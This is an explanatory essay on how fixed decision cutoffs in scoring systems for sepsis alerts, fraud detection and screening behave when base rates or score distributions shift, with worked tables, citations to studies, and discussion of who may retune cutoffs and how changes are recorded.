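# Fixed decision thresholds when base rates change, and who may retune them

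## Scores, cutoffs and base rates

Hospitals, banks, courts and public agencies use statistical models to sort large numbers of cases, such as patients who may be developing an infection, card payments that may be fraudulent and mammograms that may show a tumour. The model gives each case a score, and a higher score means the case is more likely to be positive (the patient does have the infection, or the payment is fraudulent). The system flags every case whose score is at or above a fixed value called the cutoff, which some authors call a threshold or an operating point. The institution then acts on each flagged case, for example by sending a nurse to the bedside, blocking a card or having a second reader check a mammogram.

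People usually choose the cutoff using data from before the system went live, and then tend to leave it unchanged. But the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly positive (called prevalence in medicine), changes with seasons, epidemics and waves of fraud. When it does, the same cutoff produces a different mix of errors, even though the system hasn't changed.

### From score to decision

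Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, use the term "decision rule" for the step that turns scores into a decision. For a yes-or-no question, the simplest such rule is a cutoff. Godau and colleagues looked at 53 works, published between January 2020 and early March 2023, that used the medical image datasets in their own study. Roughly three quarters of them reported no decision rule. The researchers in those cases probably used the default, which is to pick the answer with the higher score. With two possible answers, that amounts to a cutoff of 50%.

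Busy systems use a cutoff to make most of the decisions that people elsewhere make case by case. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program, scores hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) applied a cutoff of 6 to its scores, allowing at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, about 10,000 inpatients generated about 950 alerts a day. Staff still saw the other patients on their rounds, but the alerting system did not prompt a second look at them.

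Card fraud detection works in much the same way. Lucas and Jurgovsky (2020) point out in *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* that investigators can examine only a limited number of alerts. Human judgement is therefore applied after the cutoff, and only to cases above it. A reviewer can overturn one flag at a time, while whoever moves the cutoff changes hundreds of outcomes at once, including those of people whose cases no reviewer will open.

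### A worked example

An imaginary service scores 10,000 cases a week with a base rate of 2%, so 200 cases are truly positive and 9,800 are not. That base rate is realistic for some uses. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) puts the rate at which patients on general hospital wards deteriorate at about 0.02 per patient-day.

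Two numbers describe how the model performs at its cutoff. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone, here 95%, which makes the false positive rate 5%. The week then looks like this:

| | True cases | Non-cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| All | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

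The flag rate, the share of all cases that the system flags, is 6.5%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. Here it is 160 out of 650, or 24.6%. Staff therefore review about four flagged cases for each true case they find, and the system misses 40 true cases.

It may seem odd that a system with 95% specificity is wrong about three flags in four. The reason is the size of the two groups. Five per cent of 9,800 is a much bigger number than 80% of 200. In general:

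PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

With the example's figures this is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), which gives the same 24.6%. When true cases are rare, the second term in the denominator dominates, and small differences in specificity have large effects on PPV. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compare two scores at a base rate of 2%, each with a sensitivity of 99%. The score with 99% specificity has a PPV of about two thirds, and the one with 96% specificity has a PPV of about one third.

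A PPV of 25% can be acceptable. An ordinary diagnostic test would usually need at least 50%, but Romero-Brufau and colleagues argue that a ward alert is different because a false one leads only to a brief assessment, while a missed deterioration can be fatal. Their argument is good for brief assessments, but it applies less easily to a flag that blocks someone's card or counts against them in court.

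Moving the cutoff trades one kind of error for the other. Suppose the service raises its cutoff, and sensitivity falls to 70% while specificity rises to 97%. It now flags 140 true cases and 294 non-cases, so the PPV rises to 32%. The service makes 196 fewer false flags than before but misses 60 true cases instead of 40. Statistics alone can't determine whether that trade is worthwhile. *Vision-Based Facial Analysis for Screening and Symptom Estimation of Mental Health Conditions*, a review of screening tools, lists the factors that should decide it: what happens to people after a flag, how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, and how many assessments the service can carry out.

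### AUC and calibration

Published evaluations often omit the cutoff and report the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible cutoff, and the example above is one point on such a curve. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every true case scores higher than every non-case.

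Yuan, Su and Zhu (2015) note in *Threshold-Free Measures for Assessing the Performance of Medical Screening Tests* that the AUC depends on neither a cutoff nor the base rate. This makes it useful for comparing models across places with different base rates, but also a poor guide to what a model will do on a ward. Romero-Brufau and colleagues illustrate this with two sample scores. The score with the higher AUC (0.93) catches 85% of deteriorations at the cutoff they examine, but has a PPV of about 11% and produces 16 alerts a day for every 100 patients. Many wards would prefer the other score (AUC 0.88), which catches 70% of deteriorations with a PPV of 30% and six alerts a day.

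*Prediction of In-Hospital Respiratory Support Among Children Aged 2–59 Months*, a study of children with pneumonia in southern Vietnam, reports a respectable AUC of 0.84 but a PPV of about 31%. The PPV is low because only 8.6% of the children needed breathing support. A buyer who knows only a model's AUC therefore can't tell how many cases it will flag, and a steady AUC over the years is not evidence that the number of errors has stayed the same.

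Calibration is a separate property that applies when scores are meant as probabilities. A model is well calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a 10% risk, about 10% turn out positive. A model can rank cases very well and still be badly calibrated. For example, halving every probability from a calibrated model leaves the order of the cases, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but a 10% cutoff then catches only the cases whose real risk is 20% or more. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, reports that appraisals of machine-learning models across medicine have repeatedly found calibration to be the performance measure that studies most often omit.

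### Three kinds of shift

Drift is a loose term for any change over time in a deployed model's inputs, outcomes or error rates. It covers at least three kinds of change, and it matters which has happened.

In the simplest case, called prevalence shift, the base rate changes but true cases and non-cases each look the same as before. During flu season, more of the people in a waiting room have flu, but they have the same fever and cough as a flu patient in June. Other authors call this label shift, target shift or prior probability shift. Because the distribution of scores within each group doesn't change, the same share of each group clears the cutoff. Sensitivity and specificity therefore stay the same, while the PPV rises and falls with the base rate.

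In an input shift, the distribution of the model's inputs changes. In an example from Lucas and Jurgovsky, cardholders shop differently in different seasons while fraudsters carry on as usual. If a given kind of purchase is still as likely to be fraudulent as before, statisticians call this covariate shift. New equipment can cause a worse problem, because a hospital that replaces its scanner gets different images of the same anatomy, and the model may misclassify the difference as a sign of disease. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call this acquisition shift and distinguish it from a change in the patients themselves.

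Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. For example, when fraudsters adopt a new tactic, a pattern of payments that used to come from honest customers now often comes from thieves. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a patchy haze on a chest X-ray that doctors would once have labelled bacterial pneumonia. After 2020, the right label for the same image might be COVID-19 pneumonia.

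Published definitions of prevalence shift disagree about what stays fixed when the base rate P(Y) changes. Castro and colleagues hold fixed P(X|Y), the distribution of the inputs given the outcome. Lucas and Jurgovsky write the formula with P(Y|X) held fixed, the probability of the outcome given the inputs. That cannot be right for flu, because when flu is more common, a given cough is more likely to be flu, so P(Y|X) rises. A calibrated score estimates P(Y|X), so a prevalence shift spoils calibration even though the model ranks cases as well as before.

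Whether a pure prevalence shift is plausible depends on whether the outcome causes the features or the features cause the outcome. Diseases cause symptoms, so a disease can plausibly become more common while its symptoms stay the same. In credit scoring, by contrast, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) treats a borrower's behaviour as the cause and the good or bad loan as the effect. If more borrowers default, the more likely reasons are that the borrowers have changed (an input shift) or that a recession or a new loan policy has changed how likely a borrower with a given profile is to default (a concept shift).

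Shifts can also occur together. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model that its developers trained on high-resolution scans of mostly younger men, and that a clinic then uses on older men with a weaker scanner, so both the patients and the images have changed. The number of flags doesn't show the cause of a shift either. If the imaginary service went from 650 flags a week to 900, there might be more true cases, or a new machine might be raising everybody's score. Telling these apart usually requires knowing which cases really were positive, and that information comes late. In the card data that Lucas and Jurgovsky describe, the delay averages a week.

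### Four responses

An institution that suspects drift can pause the system, retune the cutoff, recalibrate the scores or retrain the model. People often confuse these options, partly because their names overlap. For example, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) separates adjusting a model's probabilities from moving its cutoff, but calls moving the cutoff "decision threshold recalibration".

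Pausing a model stops all its flags, both true and false. A pause is quick and doesn't require knowing what went wrong, but in the worked example, 160 true cases a week would go unflagged. Wong and colleagues describe how the University of Michigan paused the Epic Sepsis Model in April 2020, three to four weeks after the university's first COVID-19 hospitalization, when nurses reported too many alerts.

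Retuning changes the cutoff or the institution's target flag rate but not the model, so every case keeps its score and rank. Romero-Brufau and colleagues treat retuning as routine, saying that once a warning score is in place, a hospital can "titrate" the number of alerts, as a doctor adjusts a dose.

Recalibrating maps the old scores onto new probabilities without retraining the model. *The psychosis metabolic risk calculator (PsyMetRiC) for young people with psychosis* shows that this can require re-estimating only two numbers. PsyMetRiC's full version underestimated risk in a Spanish sample, and the researchers re-estimated the intercept, which shifts all the predictions up or down, and the slope, which stretches or compresses them. The relative weights of the predictors stayed the same.

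A correction of this kind normally preserves the order of the cases, but it leaves the flags unchanged only if somebody moves the cutoff to match. Suppose a recalibration doubles the odds for every case while the cutoff stays at 10%. A case that used to score 5.3% now scores 10%, and the system flags it. The institution has in effect lowered its cutoff by almost half, perhaps without anyone thinking of the recalibration as a decision about the cutoff.

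Retraining fits the model again on newer data. This can change how the model ranks cases, and the old cutoff has no particular meaning on the new scores, so somebody has to choose a new one. Retraining is the slowest of the four options and takes the most resources. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) report in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* that EuroSCORE, a model of heart surgery risk, went out of date quickly as patients' outcomes improved, yet its successor came about 13 years after the original. The developers of QRISK, another clinical risk model, now update it every year.

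Some remedies can be matched to the cause of the shift. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) recommend recalibrating a model when the incidence of a disease shifts, and retraining it if necessary. They recommend retraining after new treatments arrive, and list temporary deactivation among the options for sudden, unexpected events.

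### Who monitors, who authorizes, what is recorded

All of this assumes that someone can respond. Usually a vendor builds and supplies the model, and a deploying institution, such as a hospital, bank or agency, acts on its flags. They have to agree on who monitors the system and would therefore notice that weekly flags had risen from 650 to 900. They also have to agree on who may authorize a pause, a new cutoff, a recalibration or a new model, since permission for one need not include the others.

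Suppose an auditor finds that the service's weekly flags fell from 650 to 434 one spring. Customers may have started behaving differently, or someone may have raised the cutoff. The auditor may have no way to tell which happened unless someone recorded the old cutoff, the new one, the date and the reason for the change.

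## What a changed base rate does to an unchanged cutoff

A pure prevalence shift leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged, so the errors at any new base rate follow from simple formulas:

- True flags = cases × base rate × sensitivity
- Missed cases = cases × base rate × (1 − sensitivity)
- False flags = cases × (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)
- Flag rate = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)

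The PPV is still true flags divided by all flags. Dividing true flags by false flags instead makes it easier to see what a new base rate does:

true flags / false flags = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)]

The second bracket is called the positive likelihood ratio. For the imaginary service it is 0.80 / 0.05, or 16. A prevalence shift changes only the first bracket, the odds that a randomly chosen case is positive. At a base rate of 2%, those odds are 2 to 98. Multiplying them by 16 gives 32 to 98, the same ratio as the 160 true and 490 false flags in the original week.

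### The same cutoff at three base rates

This example compares the service in a normal period at its usual base rate, a quiet period at 0.5%, and an outbreak at 6%. The service scores 10,000 cases a week in all three periods.

| | Base rate 0.5% | Base rate 2% | Base rate 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 50 | 200 | 600 |
| True flags | 40 | 160 | 480 |
| False flags | 498 | 490 | 470 |
| All flags | 538 | 650 | 950 |
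| Missed cases | 10 | 40 | 120 |
| PPV | 7.4% | 24.6% | 50.5% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% | 95% |

True flags and missed cases rise and fall in proportion to the base rate. False flags hardly change, because non-cases make up nearly the whole population in all three columns. The AUC stays the same.

The total number of flags is a poor guide to changes in the base rate. Each percentage-point rise in the base rate adds 80 true flags and removes 5 false ones, a net gain of 75. When the base rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, true cases fall by three quarters but flags fall by only 17%, from 650 to 538. A manager who watches the weekly count might attribute the drop to a slow week, but staff are now reviewing more than thirteen flags per true case, up from about four.

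The outbreak is more deceptive, because from the reviewers' side the system seems to have improved. Half of their flags are now correct, where it used to be a quarter. But the service misses 120 true cases a week instead of 40, and the chance that an unflagged person is in fact a true case has risen from about 0.4% to 1.3%. (All of this assumes that the institution fixes the cutoff and lets the number of flags vary. Fixing the number of flags produces different errors.)

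The shift also miscalibrates scores that are meant as probabilities, as Evans, Weinberg and colleagues note in *Inference with generalizable classifier predictions* (2021). In the imaginary service, a case whose real risk was 10% at the old base rate has a real risk of about 26% during the outbreak, but its score stays at 10% unless somebody applies one of the standard corrections.

Godau and colleagues tested this arithmetic by training neural networks on 30 medical image tasks and measuring performance on a test set with equal numbers of each class. They then drew new test sets in which the most common class outnumbered the rarest by up to ten to one. On the 24 tasks with two possible answers, the cutoffs they had tuned on the balanced set were no longer the best for the unbalanced sets. Before any recalibration, accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, differed from its original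 value by up to 0.18. The AUC and the average of sensitivity and specificity remained reliable.

Godau and colleagues created their prevalence shifts by sampling more or fewer images from each class, which guarantees that each class looks the same as before. Their results are good evidence about what a prevalence shift does, but they don't show how often prevalence changes in hospitals without anything else changing.

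### Meehl and Rosen on cutting scores

Clinical psychologists were already facing this problem in the 1950s. They used cutoffs on test scores, which they called "cutting scores", to classify patients and predict how treatment would go. A psychologist who knows only the base rate can be right most of the time by giving every patient the more common diagnosis. Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a test is worth using only if it produces more correct decisions than that. They added that nobody could check this for most published tests, because researchers almost never reported base rates.

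The imaginary service does badly by this standard. At a base rate of 2%, it gets 9,470 of the 10,000 decisions right (160 true flags plus 9,310 non-cases left unflagged), while flagging nobody gets 9,800 right. At 0.5% the gap is wider, with about 9,490 correct decisions against 9,950. At 6% the service does slightly better than flagging nobody, with 9,410 correct decisions against 9,400.

Compared with flagging nobody, each true flag adds one correct decision and each false flag removes one, so the service does better exactly when its PPV is above 50%. With 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, this requires a base rate above about 5.9%. A change in the base rate from one month to the next can therefore change whether the same model with the same cutoff passes Meehl and Rosen's test.

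Counting correct decisions treats every error as equally bad, which few hospitals would accept. If a missed case is as bad as several false flags, the service can be worthwhile at a much lower PPV. At a 2% base rate, it produces about three false flags for each true one, so it beats flagging nobody if a missed case is more than about three times as bad as a false flag. At 0.5%, a missed case would have to be more than twelve times as bad. The people who chose the cutoff may well have considered this trade-off at 2% and accepted it, but they probably didn't agree to the one at 0.5%, and nobody asks them again when the base rate falls.

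According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen also noticed that their colleagues tended to mistake a sign's sensitivity (the chance that a patient with the disorder shows the sign) for its predictive accuracy (the chance that a patient with the sign has the disorder). In the quiet period, anyone who makes this mistake about the imaginary service will believe that 80% of its flags are correct, when only 7.4% are.

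### Whether the error rates hold still

So far the sensitivity has stayed at 80% and the specificity at 95%, which is the usual assumption in teaching texts. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats both as inherently stable "for all intents and purposes", but notes in parentheses that study design and population can make them vary with prevalence.

Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, thought that machine-learning researchers were relying on this assumption too casually. (ROC analysis is the study of the curve from which the AUC comes.) They argued that it is unreasonable to expect the error rates to stay the same when the features cause the class, or when a class contains subgroups whose frequencies change at different rates.

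Their example of the first condition, as retold in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis* (Fawcett and Flach, 2005), is a golfer who plays when the weather is pleasant and he has no other commitments. Some invented numbers show why this example is awkward. Suppose the weather is pleasant on half of all days and he is free on half, independently of the weather, so he plays on 25% of days. A program that uses only the weather predicts golf on every pleasant day. It correctly predicts every day he plays, but one third of the days without golf are pleasant days when he is busy, so its specificity is 67%.

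Now suppose the base rate of golf rises to 40%. If it rises because he has retired and is free on 80% of days, the program's specificity rises to 83%. If he is as busy as before but the weather has improved, so that 80% of days are pleasant, its specificity falls to 33%. We therefore can't tell from the new base rate alone whether specificity rose or fell.

Fawcett and Flach accepted the point about golf but denied that it generalizes. In many problems the class causes the features, as an infection causes fever and coughing. They also give the example of a factory that coats fluorescent tubes with hot vapour. As the heating elements age, more of them underheat and more tubes get uneven coatings, but each bad coating gives the same test readings as before. In both cases the base rate can change without changing the error rates.

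Fawcett and Flach conceded more on the second condition. In mobile phone fraud, the class causes the features, since fraudsters and honest customers have different calling patterns. But honest customers include business users, teenagers and people who keep a phone only for emergencies, and there are also several kinds of fraudster. If one kind grows faster than the others in its class, the overall calling pattern of that class changes, and they agreed that the error rates may then change.

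I think this concession matters more than the reply it qualifies, because most diseases have mild and severe forms. Suppose half of the imaginary service's 200 true cases are severe and half are mild, and it catches 95% of the severe ones and 65% of the mild ones, for an overall sensitivity of 80%. An outbreak then raises the number of true cases to 600. If all the extra cases are mild, sensitivity drops to 70% and the service misses 180 people. If they are all severe, sensitivity rises to 90% and it misses 60. The table above, which assumes the mix stays the same, gives 120.

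### Evidence from diagnostic tests

Fawcett and Flach ended by asking how often the assumption fails in practice, and what happens when it does. Medical research can help answer these questions, because researchers often evaluate the same diagnostic test in many groups of patients with different rates of disease.

Leeflang and colleagues (2013) examined 23 meta-analyses of such evaluations. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the results: specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, while sensitivity followed no clear pattern. Some differences reached 40 percentage points. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* reports that about one in three of the meta-analyses showed a statistically significant association, and that specificity fell on average by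 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage-point rise in prevalence.

The fall was larger for tests with specificity near 50% and smaller for those near 95%. The imaginary service starts at 95%, so the four-point rise in its base rate during the outbreak would lower its specificity only to about 94.6%. That would add roughly 40 false flags a week to the 470 in the table, which barely changes the result.

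Murad and colleagues repeated the exercise on a far larger set of 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. Within each meta-analysis, they divided the studies into four groups by prevalence. The odds of correctly identifying a true case were 1.47 times as high in the highest-prevalence group as in the lowest, and the odds of correctly clearing a non-case were only 0.47 times as high. For a test with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity in the lowest group, those ratios would raise sensitivity to about 85% and lower specificity to about 90%, which would double the false positive rate.

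Murad and colleagues discuss one reason both numbers would move in opposite directions, which is that many diseases are a matter of degree. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, when blood sugar passes a certain level, and tests make most of their mistakes on people close to the line. In a sicker population, more of the people with the disease are well past the line, where it is easy to detect, and more of the people without it are just short of the line, where a test can easily flag them by mistake. Referral can have a similar effect, because specialist clinics see more disease, and more advanced disease, than family doctors do.

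Prevalence itself may not cause these changes. Murad and colleagues suggest that it may stand in for severity, and they list other possible contributors, such as imperfect reference tests and differences in the threshold for calling a participant positive. Threshold differences are a plausible cause because a lower cutoff also raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The figures also compare studies of different patients, not one hospital in two seasons. I would take them as a warning that error rates can change, but I would not use them to predict how much they will change when flu arrives at a particular clinic.

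A single test can perform very differently in different groups of patients. *The spectrum effect* cites work by Moons and colleagues on an exercise test for coronary artery disease. The test's positive likelihood ratio was 17.0 in people with a systolic blood pressure of 100–140 mm Hg, but only 3.8 in people with higher pressure. At a base rate of 2%, the first ratio gives a PPV of about 26% and the second a PPV of about 7%. If a clinic's patients came to have higher blood pressure, its PPV could fall sharply even if the disease stayed equally common.

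Few researchers seem to look for such effects. Of the 92 systematic reviews from which Murad and colleagues drew their data, 14 discussed whether the mix of patients might affect accuracy, and seven compared results at different levels of prevalence.

### When the scores themselves move

An input shift can change the error rates while the base rate stays the same. To see how much, assume that the imaginary service's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Non-cases average 0, true cases average about 2.49, and the cutoff is about 1.64. These values give the original 95% specificity and 80% sensitivity.

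Now the hospital replaces a machine, and the new one adds half a point to the score of every non-case. The same cutoff is now 1.14 standard deviations above the average non-case instead of 1.64, so specificity drops from 95% to 87.4%. The week still has 200 true cases and the service still catches 160, but false flags rise from 490 to about 1,236.

A new machine might just as easily raise or lower everyone's score. The table shows all these possibilities at a base rate of 2%.

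| | Original scores | Non-cases up 0.5 | Everyone up 0.5 | Everyone down 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 91% | 63% |
| Specificity | 95% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 98.4% |
| True flags | 160 | 160 | 182 | 127 |
| False flags | 490 | 1,236 | 1,236 | 157 |
| Missed cases | 40 | 40 | 18 | 73 |
| PPV | 24.6% | 11.5% | 12.8% | 44.7% |
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

When only the non-cases move, they get closer to the true cases and the AUC falls a little. When everyone moves by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, so the AUC stays at 0.96 however badly the cutoff fits. An annual review that checks only the AUC would pass the service in the last two columns.

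The last column, where everyone's score falls, is the most worrying. The service raises fewer than half as many flags, and nearly half of them are correct, so the nurses who used to complain about false alarms now get fewer of them. But the service also misses 73 true cases a week instead of 40, and nurses get no alert when it misses one.

None of these changes shows up in the software, because the model, the cutoff and the version number stay the same. Staff may notice a change in their workload, but the workload can stay fairly steady while the PPV falls by more than two thirds, as it did in the quiet period.

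Even a large change in the number of flags is hard to interpret. In the earlier example, weekly flags rose from 650 to 900. A pure prevalence shift would explain the increase if the base rate had reached about 5.3%, and 47% of the flags would then be correct. A rise of about 0.2 in the scores of non-cases would explain it equally well, but then only 18% would be correct. The hospital would need to treat more sick people under the first explanation and fix a machine under the second. Reviewers who checked a random sample of 50 flags would expect to find about 24 true cases under the first explanation and about nine under the second, provided they could already determine which cases were positive.

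## Holding the cutoff fixed or holding the number of flags fixed

So far the imaginary service has flagged every case above a fixed score and let the number of flags vary. Many institutions instead flag a fixed share of cases, such as the highest-scoring 6.5% each week, and let the cutoff vary. A bank with thirty investigators may feel it has no alternative, since a flag that nobody has time to review does no good.

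The two rules can be identical when an institution sets up a system. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme that shows clinical teams the number of alerts, the PPV and the sensitivity at several possible cutoffs, and lets them choose. At the imaginary service, a team that picked "a score of 1.64" and a team that picked "650 flags a week" would have chosen the same option. They would discover the difference only when the base rate changed.

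Flagging the top 6.5% also requires a batch of cases to rank. A weekly list of patients provides one, but card payments must be approved or declined immediately, so a fraud team that wants a steady number of flags has to keep adjusting its cutoff as payments arrive. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) tested this approach on nearly 2,500 anomaly detectors, aiming for at most one alert a minute. The adjusting cutoff produced 0.43 alerts a minute and spread them evenly, while a well-chosen fixed cutoff produced 0.64. But the PPV was significantly lower with the adjusting cutoff, possibly because real anomalies come in bursts, and a rule that evens out alerts raises too few during a burst and too many between bursts.

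Some researchers would replace the flags with a ranked list of patients. *Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis* argues that this removes the burden of false positives entirely, because the system no longer classifies anyone. That seems too strong, since a nurse with time for ten patients will stop after the tenth, which amounts to an unwritten cutoff. The paper accepts that a ranking would be unsuitable for emergencies such as a rapid fall in blood oxygen.

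### The example with the flag rate held at 6.5%

The table compares the two rules during the quiet period and the outbreak. It uses the same bell curves as before.

| | Base rate 0.5%, fixed cutoff | Base rate 0.5%, fixed flag rate | Base rate 6%, fixed cutoff | Base rate 6%, fixed flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 1.64 | 1.55 | 1.64 | 1.97 |
| True flags | 40 | 41 | 480 | 419 |
| False flags | 498 | 609 | 470 | 231 |
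| All flags | 538 | 650 | 950 | 650 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 9 | 120 | 181 |
| PPV | 7.4% | 6.4% | 50.5% | 64.5% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 83% | 80% | 70% |

With a fixed cutoff, staff have more work in the outbreak and the service catches the same share of true cases as before. With a fixed flag rate, the workload stays the same, but the PPV and the number of missed cases change. In an outbreak week, reviewers would have their usual workload and almost two thirds of their flags would be correct, but 181 true cases would go unflagged. In the quiet period, they would review about 111 extra false flags to find roughly one extra true case.

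A fixed flag rate has an advantage when the scores shift but the base rate doesn't. If a new machine adds half a point to everybody's score, a fixed cutoff flags about 1,418 people a week, while a fixed flag rate of 6.5% flags the same 650 as before. The fixed flag rate therefore corrects the fault even if nobody notices it. It does less well if only the non-cases' scores rise. The service then still raises 650 flags, but they include about 129 true cases instead of 160, and it misses 71 instead of 40. Because the weekly count stays at 650 in both situations, nobody can detect either change from it.

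### Limits on PPV and sensitivity

Call the flag rate f and the base rate b. The share of all cases that are both flagged and truly positive can be written in two ways:

f × PPV = b × sensitivity

Neither PPV nor sensitivity can exceed 1, which gives two limits:

- PPV ≤ b / f
- Sensitivity ≤ f / b

These limits apply to every model, however good. In the quiet period there are only 50 true cases, so with 650 flags the PPV can't exceed 7.7%. A perfect model that still flagged 650 cases would barely improve on the service's current 6.4%, so flagging fewer cases would help reviewers much more.

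The limit on sensitivity matters once the base rate exceeds the flag rate. Suppose the outbreak gets worse and the base rate reaches 10%. There are now 1,000 true cases but still only 650 flags, so even a perfect model would miss 350 people, and the imaginary service would miss about 440.

A low sensitivity can look much better once you know the highest sensitivity possible with the same number of flags. *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction* tested a model that predicts which students will withdraw from a course. When the model flagged the top 10% of students, it found 32% of those who withdrew. The paper's figures imply a base rate of about 26%, so no model could have found more than 38% with that many flags. When the model flagged the top 30%, sensitivity rose to 63% and PPV fell from 83% to 55%.

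Hospital staff often want both a maximum number of alerts and a minimum PPV. Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues (2025), in *Partial VOROS*, work out which combinations of sensitivity and specificity satisfy both demands, and show that the answer depends on the base rate. They cite a survey of critical care physicians in South Korea whose median answer was that at least 28.5% of alerts should be correct. The imaginary service could in principle meet that standard with up to 702 flags a week at a base rate of 2% (200 true cases divided by 0.285), but only 175 at 0.5%. A hospital that has promised its reviewers both 650 flags a week and a PPV of 28.5% will break one of those promises when the base rate falls to 0.5%, whichever model it uses.

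### Error costs and staffing call for opposite changes

At the usual base rate of 2%, a case that scores 1.64 has about a 5% risk of being positive. By placing the cutoff there, the institution accepts about 18 false flags for each extra true case it would find by lowering the cutoff slightly. Across all flags, there are only about three false ones per true one, because cases well above the cutoff are much more likely to be positive. We assume the institution chose this cutoff deliberately and regards a missed case as 18 times as bad as a false flag.

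In the outbreak, the same score corresponds to a higher risk. A case at the old cutoff now has a risk of about 15%, and a case scoring about 1.19 has the 5% risk that used to justify a review. The institution should lower its cutoff to about 1.19 if the consequences of each error haven't changed, but raise it to 1.97 if its staffing hasn't changed. The next table compares these two policies.

| | Flags at 0.5% | Missed at 0.5% | Flags at 6% | Missed at 6% |
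|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error costs | 166 | 20 | 1,649 | 58 |
| Fixed cutoff | 538 | 10 | 950 | 120 |
| Constant staffing | 650 | 9 | 650 | 181 |

The fixed cutoff falls between the other two at both base rates, so leaving it unchanged is a compromise, though probably an unintended one.

Holding the flag rate fixed can perversely exclude people whose risk has risen. At the usual base rate, a patient who scores 1.8 has a risk of about 7.5%, and the service flags her. During the outbreak, the same score means a risk of about 20%, but a service that holds its flag rate at 6.5% no longer flags her.

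A statistician can calculate all of these cutoffs, but the choice between them depends on whether the institution can hire more reviewers, what else those reviewers would be doing, and how many missed cases it is willing to accept. Retuning is therefore a policy decision as well as a technical one. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of alerts for palliative care, explicitly bases its risk threshold on resources by tying it to the share of patients the alerts should cover, and values the outcomes separately.

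Error costs probably aren't constant, because reviewing the 1,649th flag of the week is more likely than reviewing the first to keep a nurse from another patient. Wang and Rachev (2026) model this in *Operating Imperfect AI*, where an algorithm handles the easy cases and sends the riskier ones to a team of experts. They prove that the best threshold for sending a case to the experts rises as their queue grows and falls as the algorithm becomes less reliable. Drift can lengthen the queue and make the algorithm less reliable at the same time. They also find a limit beyond which no threshold keeps the service safe without the queue growing forever. Past that limit, an institution needs more experts or fewer cases. In their model, the manager always knows how reliable the algorithm is, but real institutions usually have to wait for outcomes to find out.

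Hu, Li and Wager (2025), in *Optimal Targeting in Dynamic Systems*, reach a similar rule for services such as hospital admission. The hospital should always rank patients by how much they would benefit from treatment at its current level of congestion. The cutoff for admission should also depend on congestion, and should equal the expected harm to later patients from filling a place now.

The best number of people to flag can differ from the number of places when some flagged people don't respond and some unflagged people turn up anyway. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each of 100 people has a 10% chance of asking for the service, which rises to 60% if the system flags them. With 40 places, the best policy is to flag the top 60 people. With 20 places, flagging the top 20 produces exactly 20 requests, but flagging the top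 30 is slightly better because flagged people then take more of the places. This raises the average value of a filled place from 0.70 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Chan and colleagues report larger differences. In their simulation, based on sepsis data from eight New York hospitals, commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the benefit available from the best threshold. That figure is the simulation's worst result, not a typical loss in practice. Their basic model also assigns places at random among the people who ask for them, which suits an online booking system better than a ward where staff can see the sickest patients first.

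### A bank that fixed its number of alerts

U.S. Bank used SearchSpace software to score transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. According to facts its parent company agreed with the United States Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the bank followed the vendor's recommendation and set the software to produce a fixed number of alerts. Its staff reviewed up to 1,500 of these alerts a month in 2004 and 500 by 2009, although the bank had grown. The stated reason for the cuts was usually to free investigators for 22 rule-based searches, which were better at finding suspicious activity. But the bank also capped the alerts from the six busiest of those searches.

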